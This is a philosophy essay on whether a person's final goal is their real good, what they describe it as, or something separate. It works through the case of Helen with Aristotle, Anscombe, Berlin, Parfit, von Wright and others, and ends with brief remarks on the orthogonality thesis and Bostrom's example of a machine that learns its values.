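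The claim isn't trivial, because Henchey allows exceptions. Aristotle describes some people as "brutish", such as a person who is terrified of mice or one who wants to eat a child. Such behaviour is hard to understand as an attempt at a good human life. Helen's life does make sense as such an attempt, because she has a view about what is good and reasons from it quite competently.

But we know that "freind" was an attempt at "friend" because the writer usually spells it correctly, or would if we pointed out the mistake. Helen has never lived the life that Henchey says she is attempting. He can point to the fish eggs, most of which also fail, but we can find out what an egg does when nothing interferes. To do this with Helen, we would first have to decide that her habits and beliefs are interference rather than part of what she is like, and someone who thinks her goal is pleasure won't agree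 to that.

One of Henchey's own examples also raises a doubt about whether the purpose of a person's capacity is that person's goal. The purpose of a bridle-maker's craft is to make what riders need, even if the bridle-maker works only for money. Henchey uses this to show that goals can exist independently of anyone's motives. But the bridle-maker's own goal may well be money. Similarly, the purpose of Helen's capacity to wish could be to aim at the real good while her final goal is pleasure. Grönroos's interpretation is harder to believe than Henchey's, but it would support the real-good account better, because it attributes the desire for the real good to Helen herself.

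### Does Helen get her goals from experience or from reasoning?

Jessica Moss instead reads Aristotle as saying that people desire what they experience as good. If she is right, we need not suppose that Helen wants something unknown to her. Helen has repeatedly found pleasure good and has come to want it.

Sapkota (2016), in *Aristotle on Practical Wisdom and the End of Action*, describes how Moss thinks this happens in good people. By repeatedly acting well, a person gains a general impression of such activity as good. The intellect then puts this impression into a form that the person can use in deliberation, but it doesn't choose the goal. Moss relies on several passages in which Aristotle seems to say this. Aristotle writes that virtue makes the goal correct and that practical wisdom (*phronēsis*), his term for excellence in thinking about how to act, makes what leads to it correct. He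 also denies that anyone deliberates about ends.

This interpretation makes it puzzling that Helen would give up pleasure because of a thought experiment. If her goal comes from years of enjoying herself, an argument that happiness is something else ought to leave that goal unchanged. She might agree with the argument and keep wanting pleasure, as the stubborn Helen does. To acquire a new goal, she would probably need to do worthwhile things until she came to experience them as good. Her change of life would then look more like learning to want something new than correcting a mistake about what she wanted.

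Intellectualists, the other side in this debate, think that reasoning helps produce our wishes and set our ends. According to Terence Irwin, when we deliberate about what promotes happiness, we discover what it consists in and so conceive of it more precisely. On this view, Helen set out to be happy but reasoned badly about what that involves. A better argument could correct her, and she would be right to say that she had been mistaken. Intellectualists can therefore explain the Helen who goes back to medicine much more easily than Moss can. But the fact that reasoning corrected her conception of happiness doesn't show that she wished for worthwhile activity before she reasoned her way to it.

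Sapkota defends intellectualism by reading the line about virtue and the goal in context. Aristotle has just asked why a person who is already good would need practical wisdom, given that a healthy person doesn't need to know medicine. He answers that even if such a person already had the right goal, they would still need practical wisdom to work out how to achieve it. But a little later he denies that anyone can be fully good without practical wisdom. If this reading is right, the line describes a supposition made for the sake of argument, so it supports Moss less than it seems to.

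Sapkota also uses the case of the incontinent person, who knows what he ought to do but gives in to temptation. He has the right goal, at least in some sense, without being virtuous, so virtue can't be necessary for having the right goal. Moss might answer that the incontinent person grasps the goal only incompletely. But then, Sapkota argues, Moss has to explain where a complete grasp comes from, and habit alone doesn't seem to be enough. A person can grow up with a vague sense that generosity is good and still need to think hard about what it requires when two friends need the same money.

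This objection is convincing about complete knowledge of a goal, but less convincing about having the goal at all. Sapkota himself agrees with Moss that habit can supply a rather indeterminate goal. Perhaps Helen grew up vaguely wanting to live well, then filled in the details with a theory about pleasure. That would be enough to explain how she could later correct her theory, without the innate desire that Grönroos describes.

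Aquinas gives roughly this kind of answer in the *Summa Theologiae*, I-II, question 1, article 7, where he distinguishes the last end that everyone shares from the different things in which people look for it. He says that everyone likes what is sweet, but some like the sweetness of wine best and others that of honey. The best sweet thing is the one that most pleases the person with the best taste, and likewise the most complete good is the one a person with well-ordered affections desires as his last end.

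Aquinas then considers an objection that also applies to Helen. Sinners turn away from their true good, so they seem not to have the same last end as everyone else. He replies that they turn away from what their last end really consists in, but they still aim to reach that end and mistakenly look for it in other things. He can therefore say that Helen has the same last end as a good doctor, even though she doesn't want the doctor's life.

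## Could Helen's goal be exactly what she says it is?

Helen says her final goal is to get as much pleasure as possible, and she lives accordingly. According to the descriptivist, if she pursues pleasure as pleasure, then pleasure is her goal, even if she is wrong about happiness.

### Oedipus and Jocasta

In the Greek myth, Oedipus marries Jocasta without knowing that she is his mother. When he kisses Jocasta he kisses his mother, whatever he believes about her. But what he wants depends on what he believes. Before the wedding, he could truthfully have said that he wanted to marry Jocasta and did not want to marry his mother. Ralph was in the same position when he wanted the police to arrest the man in the trench coat but not the mayor.

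The descriptivist can explain these cases by pointing to our reason for mentioning people's desires, which is to explain what they do. The explanation works only if we describe things as they saw them. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a man flips a switch to turn on the light, and so alerts a prowler he doesn't know about. Davidson thinks the man did one thing that we can describe in several ways. His desire for light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler.

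Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention*, also held that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, illustrates this with a cook who chops vegetables on a board without noticing the soap on it. The cook means to make a salad, but not to put soap in it. Anscombe thought we can understand someone's desire for a thing only if we know what seems good to them about it. In a passage quoted in *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009), she writes that "a man should see what he wants under the aspect of some good", and she allows that he may be wrong to see it that way.

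Helen swims because she wants pleasure and believes swimming is pleasant. An unnoticed desire to do worthwhile things well would add nothing to this explanation and would make her decision to leave medical training harder to understand.

This is a good argument against the claim that Helen wants to do worthwhile things well, but a much weaker one against the claim that she wants happiness, because she sees her goal as happiness too. We can't replace "Jocasta" with "his mother" when we report what Oedipus wants, even though they are the same woman. If happiness and pleasure are not even the same thing, it would be odd if we could replace "happiness" with "pleasure" when we report what Helen wants.

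### Can Helen be wrong about what she wants?

Helen is sincere and thoughtful, and nobody is better placed to know what she wants. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, think that we should normally take such people at their word. In their example, Millie says that she wants some milk, but the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. If someone objects that she really wants *fresh* milk, Millie doesn't have to take anything back, because she wants milk and she wants fresh milk. Brigitte, by contrast, lives just outside Paris but tells people that she lives in Paris, and she has to back down when someone presses her.

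We can try the same test on Helen. If a friend tells her that she wants happiness, not pleasure, she can answer that she wants both. After she returns to medicine at forty, she can still say she wanted pleasure in her thirties. She only has to take back her claim that pleasure is happiness. So the descriptivist is right that "Helen wants pleasure" was true.

But a true report of a desire may leave out part of what would satisfy it. Millie wants milk but doesn't drink the spoiled milk, though she could easily get to it and thinks it is the only milk available. Since people are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires, Grant and Phillips-Brown conclude that Millie has no desire that just any milk would satisfy. In a similar example from Fara's *Specifying Desires* (2013), Fiona wants to catch a fish, but a poisoned minnow wouldn't satisfy her. Perhaps Helen likewise wants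 pleasure, but pleasure that wasn't happiness wouldn't satisfy any of her desires.

Farokhi rejects this view of desire and defends the standard one, on which Jamie's desire to have a Persian rug is satisfied if and only if Jamie has a Persian rug. The argument about Millie is also hard to apply to Helen. Millie says she wants milk even though she already knows the milk is spoiled, whereas Helen turns away from pleasure only after she learns that it isn't happiness. The descriptivist can say that by then Helen has a different desire.

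Helen's authority about her own goal has limits. Anscombe describes a man who pumps poisoned water into a house in order to kill the members of a government. If a court charges him with murder, he can't escape by announcing that he has decided his intention was only to earn his pay. He usually knows his intentions better than we do, but he can't make them whatever he says they are. *How Verbal Reports of Desire May Mislead* warns that listeners can also read too much into an honest report. Someone on the way to the dentist may say that she doesn't want to go, but we shouldn't conclude that she has no desire that moves her to go. Helen's statement that she wants pleasure is good evidence that she does, but it doesn't show that she wants nothing else.

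### Berlin's warning

Suppose Helen's sister decides that Helen really wants to be a doctor. The sister enrols Helen in medical school, locks up her swimming things, and tells her that nobody is forcing her because this is what she wanted all along. The descriptivist can simply reply that Helen didn't want to be a doctor.

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin warned against reasoning like the sister's. He thought that people who value "positive" liberty, which is being one's own master, are easily led to divide a person into a "real", rational self and an everyday self that needs discipline. They can then decide what the real self wants and bully the everyday self on its behalf.

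Berlin accepts that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for the sake of a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue if they were more enlightened. This implies at most that they wouldn't resist if they were wiser. But he objects to the further claim that they are already aiming at the goal, and so have chosen it themselves. He calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what a man would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses. Anyone who equates the two can coerce him and deny that it is coercion.

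The most ambitious version of the real-good account invites this abuse because it implies that Helen wants the work she turned down. But the risk of abuse doesn't make it false, and the sister must also assume that wanting an end means consenting to whatever would bring it about. That assumption is false on any account of final goals. Paul wants to be healthy, but a doctor who knows that his tonic is useless still has no right to inject him against his will.

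The descriptivist account would not keep Helen safe either. A brother who took her at her word could force her to take a drug that induces euphoria, on the grounds that she wants pleasure and he knows better than she does how to get it. Berlin himself concedes that a similar trick is possible with negative liberty, since one can say that only the "real" man within has a right to be left alone. Helen is protected from both relatives because they need her consent, whether her goal is pleasure or happiness.

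### If getting what she wants is good for her

The arguments so far concern what Helen wants, but one theory of what is *good* for people would also help the descriptivist. Some philosophers hold the simple desire-fulfilment theory, on which well-being consists in getting what one wants. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, defends it against what he describes as a consensus that only the desires a person would have if better informed should count. If Murphy is right and Helen wants pleasure, then pleasure is good for her because she wants it. Her goal and her good would coincide, as they do on the real-good account, but her desires would determine her good, rather than her good determining her goal.

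Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* gives several arguments for such theories. One starts from Peter Railton's idea that what is good for a person must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. It is hard to believe that a career that will never interest Helen could benefit her. *Which Desires are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2017) argues that being genuinely attracted to something matters for well-being in a way that merely being disposed to pursue it does not. Helen is genuinely attracted to pleasure but, as far as anyone can tell, not to medicine.

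Critics point out that desires can rest on ignorance. In Heathwood's example, a man longs for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has become severely allergic to cherries. Heathwood replies that eating the pie is good in itself for him but bad for him overall, because being ill will frustrate so many of his other desires. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, he gives a similar defence of other desires that critics call defective, including irrational and pointless ones. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) objects that the simplest theory counts too much. It implies that if I once felt sorry for a sick stranger and wanted him to be cured, his recovery years later would make my life go better, even if I never heard about it. In *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, Lukas doesn't think this is enough reason to reject the theory. Helen's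 desire is about her own life, so her case doesn't depend on whether Parfit's objection succeeds.

More troubling for the descriptivist, we can't use the theory to judge how well Helen's life has gone until we know what she wanted. Heathwood notes that on standard versions, a desire is fulfilled if the desired state of affairs occurs, whether or not the person knows. If Helen wanted happiness, and happiness is doing worthwhile things well, her strongest desire was never fulfilled in her eighty years. *The Elements of Well-Being* describes a sleuth who dies wrongly believing she has solved her case. A hedonist thinks this didn't reduce her welfare. Someone who thinks welfare is getting what one wants may well think it did, and could say the same about Helen.

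The usual refinements of desire theory don't remove the difficulty. Most desire theorists count only desires for things for their own sake, so if a woman wants snow in the mountains just for her skiing trip and then cancels it, the snow does her no good. But it is unclear whether Helen wants pleasure for its own sake in the relevant sense if she wants it because she takes it to be happiness. Parfit suggests counting only preferences about a whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole. He imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but makes people wake up every morning with an intense desire for another dose, which they can always satisfy. Addicts would have many more satisfied desires, yet most people would prefer a life without the drug. On this view, Helen's preference about her whole life would matter most, but we would still have to decide whether it is a preference for a pleasant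 life or for a happy one.

The desire theory of well-being gives the descriptivist some help. Suppose that happiness is whatever is good for Helen, and that what is good for her is getting what she wants. If happiness were the only thing she wanted, she would want only to get what she wants, and nothing in particular would count as getting it. A desire theorist therefore has reason to look for something more definite that Helen wants, and pleasure is the obvious candidate. But a descriptivist doesn't have to accept the desire theory. He can say that Helen's goal is pleasure and that achieving it has been bad for her.

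### Which description counts?

Helen would say that she wants pleasure, happiness, and a good life. A descriptivist needs a reason to treat "pleasure" as the description of her final goal. He might point out that she uses it to make decisions, choosing between plans by asking which will be more enjoyable. But people often decide by whichever description is easier to apply. Leo chooses his meals by asking which will keep him lean, even though he is trying to be healthy.

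Anscombe's example of a man at a pump shows how one action can fit several descriptions. The man is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, supplying the house, poisoning the people in it and bringing about a change of government. As Millgram explains, each description answers the question "Why?" about the one before. The man also hopes that the new government will bring about utopia, but he doesn't understand how it would, so Anscombe doesn't count bringing about utopia as part of what he is doing.

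Helen has a definite idea of how getting pleasure makes her happy, since she thinks that happiness consists in pleasure. So happiness isn't her utopia, something she hopes for vaguely while she pursues pleasure, as a descriptivist might say. Her idea may be false, but according to Millgram, Anscombe seems to allow that an ignorant man could believe a dignified official who claimed to be cancelling an eclipse. "Trying to be happy" can therefore be a correct description of what Helen is doing even if she is wrong about happiness.

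The descriptivist also has to explain the difference between Helen, who corrects a mistake at forty, and Joan, who gives up her health to win races. If Helen's goal used to be pleasure and is now something else, both women have changed their goals. He can answer that Helen corrected a belief and took up a new goal as a result, whereas Joan learned nothing new about health. But if the correction alone made Helen stop pursuing pleasure as her goal, she presumably wanted happiness already.

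Even "pleasure" may describe Helen's goal less clearly than it seems to. She might think that pleasure is a single kind of feeling, and that a swim gives her more of it than a crossword. If she does and Parfit is right, she is wrong about pleasure as well as happiness. Parfit denies that there is any such feeling. He compares satisfying an intense thirst, listening to music, solving an intellectual problem and knowing that one's child is happy, and finds no distinctive quality that they share. He thinks these experiences are alike in that we want them while we are having them. A descriptivist who replies that Helen wants pleasure, whatever it turns out to be, treats pleasure just as his opponent treats happiness.

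He could insist that Helen doesn't need a theory of pleasure to pursue it. *The Elements of Well-Being* treats pleasure as essentially discernible by introspection. If that is right, she can tell when she is enjoying herself, just as people can recognise cats without knowing zoology. This reply is fair, and it gives pleasure an advantage over happiness, since people can be wrong about whether they are happy. But it implies that Helen's goal is the thing she recognises, even if she would describe it wrongly.

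### The broadest description

The descriptivist could adopt a rule that the broadest description determines the final goal. "Broadest" should mean "at the end of a person's chain of reasons" rather than "vaguest". "A fish" is a vaguer description than "a fish big enough for dinner and safe to eat", but Fiona won't be satisfied with every fish. The description at the end of the chain explains why a person pursues things under her other descriptions, and she would keep it if she found that the descriptions conflicted. For Leo this is "health", not "being lean". For the Helen who goes back to medicine, it is "happiness".

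This rule makes the descriptivist account much more plausible. A person corrects a mistake when she keeps the last description and revises an earlier one, and she changes her goal when she replaces the last description. The rule also makes sense of the stubborn Helen, who agrees that pleasure isn't happiness and carries on as before. Her last description is "pleasure", at least by then, so we needn't suppose that she secretly wants something else.

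But under this rule, pleasure is no longer the final goal of the Helen who changes course. She wants happiness *de dicto*, meaning that she wants whatever happiness is. If happiness is doing worthwhile things well, her years of pleasure didn't give it to her. The descriptivist might reply that her last description is "whatever I *take* happiness to be", which pleasure did fit. But then, if she owned some spoons, a pill that convinced her that happiness is owning spoons would give her everything she wanted. Helen would surely refuse the pill, because she wants to be right about happiness, much as Plato says that nobody is satisfied with what only seems good.

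Helen may come to think that a good life requires more than happiness, and decide that a good life is what she wanted most. Choosing "a good life" as her last description wouldn't make pleasure her goal again either, because she could be just as wrong about what a good life is.

So the descriptivist and the defender of the real-good account can agree that this Helen wanted happiness and didn't get it, but they still disagree about why happiness was her goal. The descriptivist thinks it was her goal because she pursued everything else as a way of being happy. He can still deny that she wanted to do worthwhile things well, just as Oedipus didn't want to marry his mother. They also disagree about Ebenezer, who simply prefers money to everything else. By the descriptivist's rule, his final goal is money, even if it is ruining his life.

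## Can a final goal be separate from the agent's own good?

The separationist isn't puzzled that Ebenezer's love of money may be ruining his life, because people pursue all sorts of things for their own sake, whether or not they benefit from them. The stubborn Helen, for example, agrees that pleasure isn't happiness but still pursues pleasure. Hugo, a stonemason, has spent his working life on a cathedral that nobody now alive will see finished, and the dust has damaged his lungs. He agrees with his doctor that he would be better off keeping bees, but he continues to work on the cathedral.

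The original Helen differs because she wants pleasure only as happiness, so her own good is one of her reasons. The separationist can accept this as a fact about Helen, but denies that we can infer anything from it about final goals in general.

### Where the question "Why?" stops

In *The Good of Man*, a chapter of *The Varieties of Goodness*, G. H. von Wright also looks for a person's ultimate end by asking why until the answers run out. He uses "psychological eudaimonism" for the doctrine that people do every purposeful act ultimately for their own happiness. He thinks it "sheer nonsense" to say that every chain of reasons must end there, and Hugo's ends with the cathedral. People may also do something they consider good for them for a different reason. For example, Hugo might sit down to a healthy lunch because he has to wait for the mortar to set.

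Von Wright doubts that Aristotle held the doctrine, since Aristotle says that we would choose pleasure and honour even if they led to nothing else. On von Wright's reading, *eudaimonia* is special only because nobody can want it as a means, so people can also want many other things for their own sake.

Critics have nevertheless accused Aristotle of trying to prove that all chains of reasons end in the same place. In *Nicomachean Ethics* I.2 he says that we can't choose everything for the sake of something else, because the process would go on for ever and our desire would be empty. So each chain has to stop somewhere, but it doesn't follow that there is one place where they all stop. Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, compares this to inferring from "All fathers have a child" that there is a child whom all fathers have. If D(x, y) means that someone does x for the sake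 of y, the mistake is to go from

∀x ∃y D(x, y): for every action, there is some end that it is for

to

∃y ∀x D(x, y): there is some end that every action is for.

In *Intention*, Anscombe criticises the supposed proof, though she still thinks there must be some chains of reasons if anyone is to act intentionally.

Aristotle may not have made this mistake. Vranas (2005) points out in *Aristotle on the Best Good* that the sentence is conditional. Roughly, if there is an end of everything we do, and we don't choose everything for the sake of something else, then this end will be the best good. The reasoning is fallacious if Aristotle uses the second condition to establish the first, as some commentators think he does. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* suggests that he means a branching tree of purposes with a single highest good at the top, and that he allows for more than one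 tree. Hugo could have one tree with the cathedral at the top and another with his daughter's happiness at the top.

These readings defend Aristotle by denying that he tried to prove that everyone has a single final end. Anyone who believes that everyone has such an end therefore needs another argument for it. Even a successful argument would not show what that end is, since everything Hugo did could be for the sake of the cathedral.

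Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* rejects the more casual argument that because people usually enjoy getting what they want, enjoyment must be what they were after. The futurist Greg Stock once told him that pills would simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that the real thing couldn't compete. Yudkowsky answered that he would make sure never to take them, because he values the discovery as well as the joy. He also points out that a consequence of an action need not be the only reason for it. If he takes ibuprofen while writing a blog post, he will be in less pain, but he may also be taking it so that he can finish the post.

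Yudkowsky uses "happiness" to mean a state of mind, so Aristotle could agree with all of this. Someone who wants to live well, not just feel good, would presumably refuse the pill too. The essay is therefore better evidence against Helen's theory of happiness than against the view that everyone wants to be happy. Yudkowsky lists art, science, love, freedom and friendship among the things he values for themselves, but a eudaimonist will say that they are all parts of a good life.

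### Giving up one's own good

Self-sacrifice seems to be a clearer case of pursuing something other than one's own good. *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being* (Mariqueo-Russell, 2023) discusses Mark Overvold's definition, on which an act is self-sacrificial if the agent does it voluntarily, expects it to leave her worse off, and correctly predicts that some alternative would have been more in her interest. In an example from Stephen Darwall, Sheila has a disease that will destroy her memory. She could cure it with a fairly cheap medicine with no side effects, but she prefers to spend the money on rebuilding a war-ravaged city, and she will end up confused about where her money went.

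Sheila's case is a problem for the theory that well-being consists in getting what one wants. If she acts on her strongest desires, the theory seems to imply that giving the money away is the best thing she could do for herself. Mariqueo-Russell defends the theory by denying that desires always motivate people in proportion to their strength. Sheila's altruism might move her to act against the overall balance of her own desires, which would leave her worse off. This allows for some self-sacrifice, but perhaps not the most wholehearted kind, because if Sheila wants to rebuild the city more than anything else, the theory still seems to imply that she benefits. The separationist can say that she got what she wanted and that it was bad for her.

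Aristotle discusses a similar case in *Nicomachean Ethics* IX.8. He says that a good man will die for his friends or country if necessary, and that by doing so he gains nobility and assigns the greater good to himself. Berkovski (2011), in *Prichard's Heresy*, finds this strange, since one would expect the greater good to go to the friends or the country. He suggests that the man's gain may be avoiding disgrace. That is easier to understand, but it makes the sacrifice look rather self-interested.

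W. F. R. Hardie argues in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics* that Aristotle can't consistently say that the man who dies achieves happiness, because he defines happiness as excellent activity over a complete life. Aristotle says that such a man prefers one great action to many trivial ones, but Hardie sees no reason why the rest of his life should have been trivial, since he might have become a professor of philosophy or a prime minister.

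H. A. Prichard, as Berkovski reconstructs his argument, thought that Aristotle was committed to a selfish view of motivation. Aristotle says that people pursue even their ultimate ends "as good", and Prichard took this to mean good for themselves. But Berkovski distinguishes the claim that a person's goal must be good *for him* from the weaker claim that it must be good for *someone*. People often value generosity and courage because these virtues benefit others, which fits the weaker claim better. With this distinction, the separationist can agree with Anscombe that people must see some good in what they want. Hugo, for example, sees good in the cathedral but thinks that other people will get most of it.

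### A happiness that includes everything

Perhaps Hugo's happiness includes the cathedral rather than competing with it. On the inclusive conception, pursuing happiness means following a plan for one's desires, whereas a *dominant* end, in Hardie's terms, is a single thing such as philosophy. An inclusive plan can include any desire, even the desire for other people to be happy, so pursuing happiness in this sense doesn't make anyone selfish. "Even the martyr plans to do what he wants to do," Hardie writes. The martyr is self-centred only in that the plan is his own, concerns his own desires, and succeeds by satisfying them.

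This reply deals with every counterexample so far, but if happiness is the success of whatever plan a person has, saying that everyone who makes plans wants to be happy tells us nothing about what they want. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay went further and proposed calling the final reason for any action "happiness" by convention, as people write "QED" at the end of a proof. Hugo and Ebenezer would then both want happiness, but neither could be wrong about it in the way Helen is supposed to be, because whatever they finally wanted would count as happiness.

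On a more substantial version of the reply, caring for others is part of living well for human beings, whether or not it is part of their plans. Aristotle gives a reason for thinking so when he says that the final good must be sufficient not just for a person living alone but also for his parents, children, wife, friends and fellow citizens, because human beings are social by nature. This implies that a recluse who cares about nobody is missing something even if his life goes exactly as planned.

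Something can be part of living well even if people don't want it for that reason. Von Wright imagines a king who delights in the happiness of his subjects and gives up his so-called personal happiness for their sake. Von Wright accepts that the king's happiness consists in this work, but thinks it would be a distortion to say that the king does it to be happy rather than to make his subjects happy.

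The test we used for Helen supports von Wright. Suppose somebody convinces the king that his subjects' happiness contributes nothing to his own. If he keeps working for them, their happiness was a final goal of his in its own right. Helen's change of course suggested, by the same test, that pleasure was not her final goal. The eudaimonist may answer that the king would be miserable if he abandoned his subjects. He probably would be, but only because he already cares about them.

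The king could have two reasons for governing as he does, as Aristotle thinks people do when they choose honour. If governing that way did not help him live well, he would still have the other reason. So the eudaimonist can say that wanting to live well is one of the king's reasons, but not that it is his only one.

### An argument from interpretation

LeBar and Goldberg, in *Psychological Eudaimonism and Interpretation in Greek Ethics*, defend a different claim from the one that von Wright attacks, though they give it the same name. They say that each person has a "dominant" desire to live well, meaning one that lasts and is strong enough to overcome competing motives when the person calls on it. This sounds like something that psychologists would have to check person by person. LeBar and Goldberg think that we can establish it by considering what it takes to regard someone as rational:

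1. We can interpret other people as rational only by ascribing to them the beliefs, desires and other attitudes that we would have in their place.
2. A dominant desire to live well is essential to understanding ourselves as practically rational.
3. So if we are to regard someone as rational, we must ascribe to them a dominant desire to live well.
4. The "persons" whom psychological eudaimonism is about are just those beings whom we interpret as rational.
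5. So every person has a dominant desire to live well.

They call step 3 a "transcendental" claim, because it says what has to be the case if interpretation is to be possible at all.

Step 1 comes from Donald Davidson. An interpreter who knows nothing of a speaker's language might notice that he says "Lah" when and only when it is snowing. She can take the word to mean that it is snowing only if she assumes that he believes it is snowing, as she would in his place. Likewise, if he says "Jitwat ugum" and points to a bowl of sugar whenever he sees it beside a bowl of salt, she must make assumptions about both what he believes and what he wants before she can translate him. She can sometimes ascribe beliefs or desires she finds odd, but only against a background of others she shares.

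LeBar and Goldberg admit that this principle doesn't show that people share any particular desire, so the argument depends mostly on step 2. They defend that step with an argument from Aristotle. People want many things for their own sake, and these often conflict. Any choice between them will be arbitrary unless some further end settles the conflicts, and the Greek philosophers thought that only the end of living well could settle them. A person who had that end but did not desire it would find that her motives constantly conflicted with it. LeBar and Goldberg also appeal to Plato's *Philebus*, where Socrates and Protarchus agree that human beings want neither a life of pure pleasure nor a life of pure knowledge. Only a mixture of the two satisfies their desire to live well.

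LeBar and Goldberg imagine Andrea, a lawyer who likes to get to the office early, wants her husband to do the shopping and prefers red wine with dinner. They think that if we keep asking her why, her answers can end only with living well. Von Wright denies this, but LeBar and Goldberg would not be satisfied just because Andrea had run out of things to say. In their view, people discover how their ends fit together only by reflecting on their lives as a whole, so Hugo's answer about the cathedral doesn't settle the matter either.

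Still, it is unclear why living well has to settle conflicts. Hugo can settle most of his by asking what would be best for the cathedral. His life might be narrow, but his choices wouldn't be arbitrary. LeBar and Goldberg reply that no other way of organising one's ends is stable under reflection. This may be true of most people, but LeBar and Goldberg also concede that the Greeks didn't think it conceptually impossible for a rational being to lack the desire to live well. Step 2 is about how *we* have to understand ourselves. If Hugo has reflected and still puts the cathedral first, he has some reason to doubt that Step 2 applies to him.

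The last step of the argument is also open to doubt, because someone might not have a desire even if we have to ascribe it to her to make sense of her. LeBar and Goldberg mention Jerry Fodor, who thinks that desires will turn out to be as objective as the calcium in a mineral. Someone who agrees with him will want evidence about the person herself. LeBar and Goldberg reply that we can't identify anyone's desires without asking what it would make sense for her to want, and that identifying calcium involves no such question.

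### Robbers, saints and Medea

Kant offers a rival account, in which practical rationality means acting on principles we give ourselves, whatever we happen to want. LeBar and Goldberg reply that philosophers since Hegel have doubted whether we can work out what to do from such formal principles. They add that Kant himself thought all "dependent" rational beings, such as humans, seek their own happiness. He took happiness to be the satisfaction of all one's inclinations, but inclinations compete for time and energy. LeBar and Goldberg argue that a person needs some idea of living well to decide between them.

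They then consider several people who seem not to want to live well. A bank robber who kills a guard wants money and what it can buy, so he wants to live well but is wrong about what that takes. Someone may try to destroy himself because he despairs of ever living well. Someone who stays on the couch watching reruns when he knows he ought to exercise is weak-willed, but we can call him that only because his will usually works.

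Helen's case is like the robber's, but without violence. If LeBar and Goldberg are right, she has a dominant desire to live well and a false belief about what living well is. Their argument supports only the claim that she wants happiness *de dicto*, since it doesn't address which life is the good one.

Sheila is a harder case for LeBar and Goldberg because, as they describe her, she doesn't see her own well-being as a reason to do anything. They argue that if she thinks a life devoted to others is the one most worth living, she does want to live well, and that if her devotion has no point, she isn't acting for reasons at all. Sheila could answer that the point is to make other people better off. LeBar and Goldberg reply that she would then be treating other people's well-being as a reason but not her own, which is too arbitrary for us to understand.

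To remove the arbitrariness from the example, suppose that Sheila counts her own well-being as exactly as important as anyone else's. Buying the medicine would help one person and giving the money away will help thousands, so she gives it away. She has a consistent way to settle conflicts between her ends, and most people would understand her even if they wouldn't do the same. But she mainly wants people's lives to go well, and hers is only one of them. LeBar and Goldberg could insist that she must think this is the best way for her to live. Perhaps she does, but she thinks so because of what it does for the city, just as the king governs for the sake of his subjects.

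They respond differently to the case of Sheldon, who suffers from a deep psychosis and harms himself for no reason. They accept that some human beings lack the desire to live well, but say that such people are beyond the reach of rational discourse and need care rather than advice. These people are not counterexamples, because step 4 excludes them from the "persons" the conclusion covers.

In Euripides' play, Medea kills her children in her fury at Jason, who has left her for another woman. Epictetus thought she wrongly judged this to be the best thing to do, while Galen thought her anger overpowered her reason. LeBar and Goldberg can accept either interpretation. If Epictetus is right, Medea wanted to live well and made a terrible mistake about how to do it. If Galen is right, she was not acting rationally by the end.

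They could deal with any apparent counterexample in one of these two ways. This doesn't refute their argument, which is about what we mean by calling people rational and doesn't predict what people will do. But it does mean that more cases can't support the argument, so it depends entirely on its premises. The stubborn Helen shows how much accepting those premises commits us to. She says she doesn't care about happiness, so LeBar and Goldberg must say either that she thinks a pleasant life is a life lived well, whatever she calls it, or that nobody can reason with her. The second is hard to believe of someone who has just followed an argument about happiness and accepted its conclusion.

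### An agent we can predict but not reason with

Suppose a stranger moves to Hugo's town and spends every day building towers of exactly nine stones. She is good at it. She finds new quarries, bargains for carts and stays away from the river when it is likely to flood. After a month her neighbours can predict fairly well where she will go and what she will do. But she can give no reason why there should be towers, and she cares how her own life goes only when it affects her building.

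Davidson's principle doesn't by itself prevent us from interpreting her. Most of what she believes about quarries and floods is what we would believe in her place, and Davidson allows for oddities against that kind of background. But LeBar and Goldberg further claim that a dominant desire to live well is essential to practical rationality. If they are right, we must either find a way to see the towers as her idea of living well or stop regarding her as rational in their sense.

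If we choose the second option, we can no longer use their argument to work out what she is after. It doesn't show that she secretly wants to live well, or that she would put down her stones if she learned that the towers did her no good. It also doesn't show that she will be bad at finding stones, so it doesn't refute the "orthogonality thesis" in writing about AI, which is roughly the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Davidson says that something we could never understand in terms of our own beliefs and values would be "a creature without what we mean by 'thoughts'". If that were true of the stranger, we might have to say that, strictly speaking, she had no final goal. Her neighbours could still predict that there would be more towers by the end of the week, but they couldn't persuade her to stop by telling her that there is more to life.

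## What decides what a misdescribed goal is really for?

Telling Helen that there is more to life might well work, at least if she is the Helen who goes back to medicine at forty. That Helen wanted whatever happiness is but had described it wrongly. But a person's goal can differ from their description of it only if something else determines what the goal is.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about superintelligent machines, imagines a machine whose goal is to realise whatever values he has described in an envelope. What he wrote settles what the machine's goal is really for. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, uses the example to explain how an agent can learn about its final goal without changing it. The machine's guesses about what Bostrom wrote will change as it finds out more about him, but the writing stays the same. Helen has no such envelope, but philosophers have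 suggested three things that could settle what her goal is really for: the way people use the word "happiness", what she would want if she were better informed, and the kind of creature she is.

Most of these philosophers were trying to explain what is good, or what is good for a person, not what anybody's goal is. Their theories are relevant to Helen's goal only because she wants whatever happiness is, so we could learn from a correct theory of happiness what would satisfy her.

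### What the word refers to

In 1750 nobody knew that water was H2O. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the rivers and seas contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. People there call it "water" too. As Freiman (2014) explains in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, Putnam thought that even in 1750 the word referred to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, although people on both planets would have described the liquid in the same way. Putnam and Saul Kripke concluded that speakers' causal connections with the stuff around them, rather than descriptions in their heads, determine what such words refer to.

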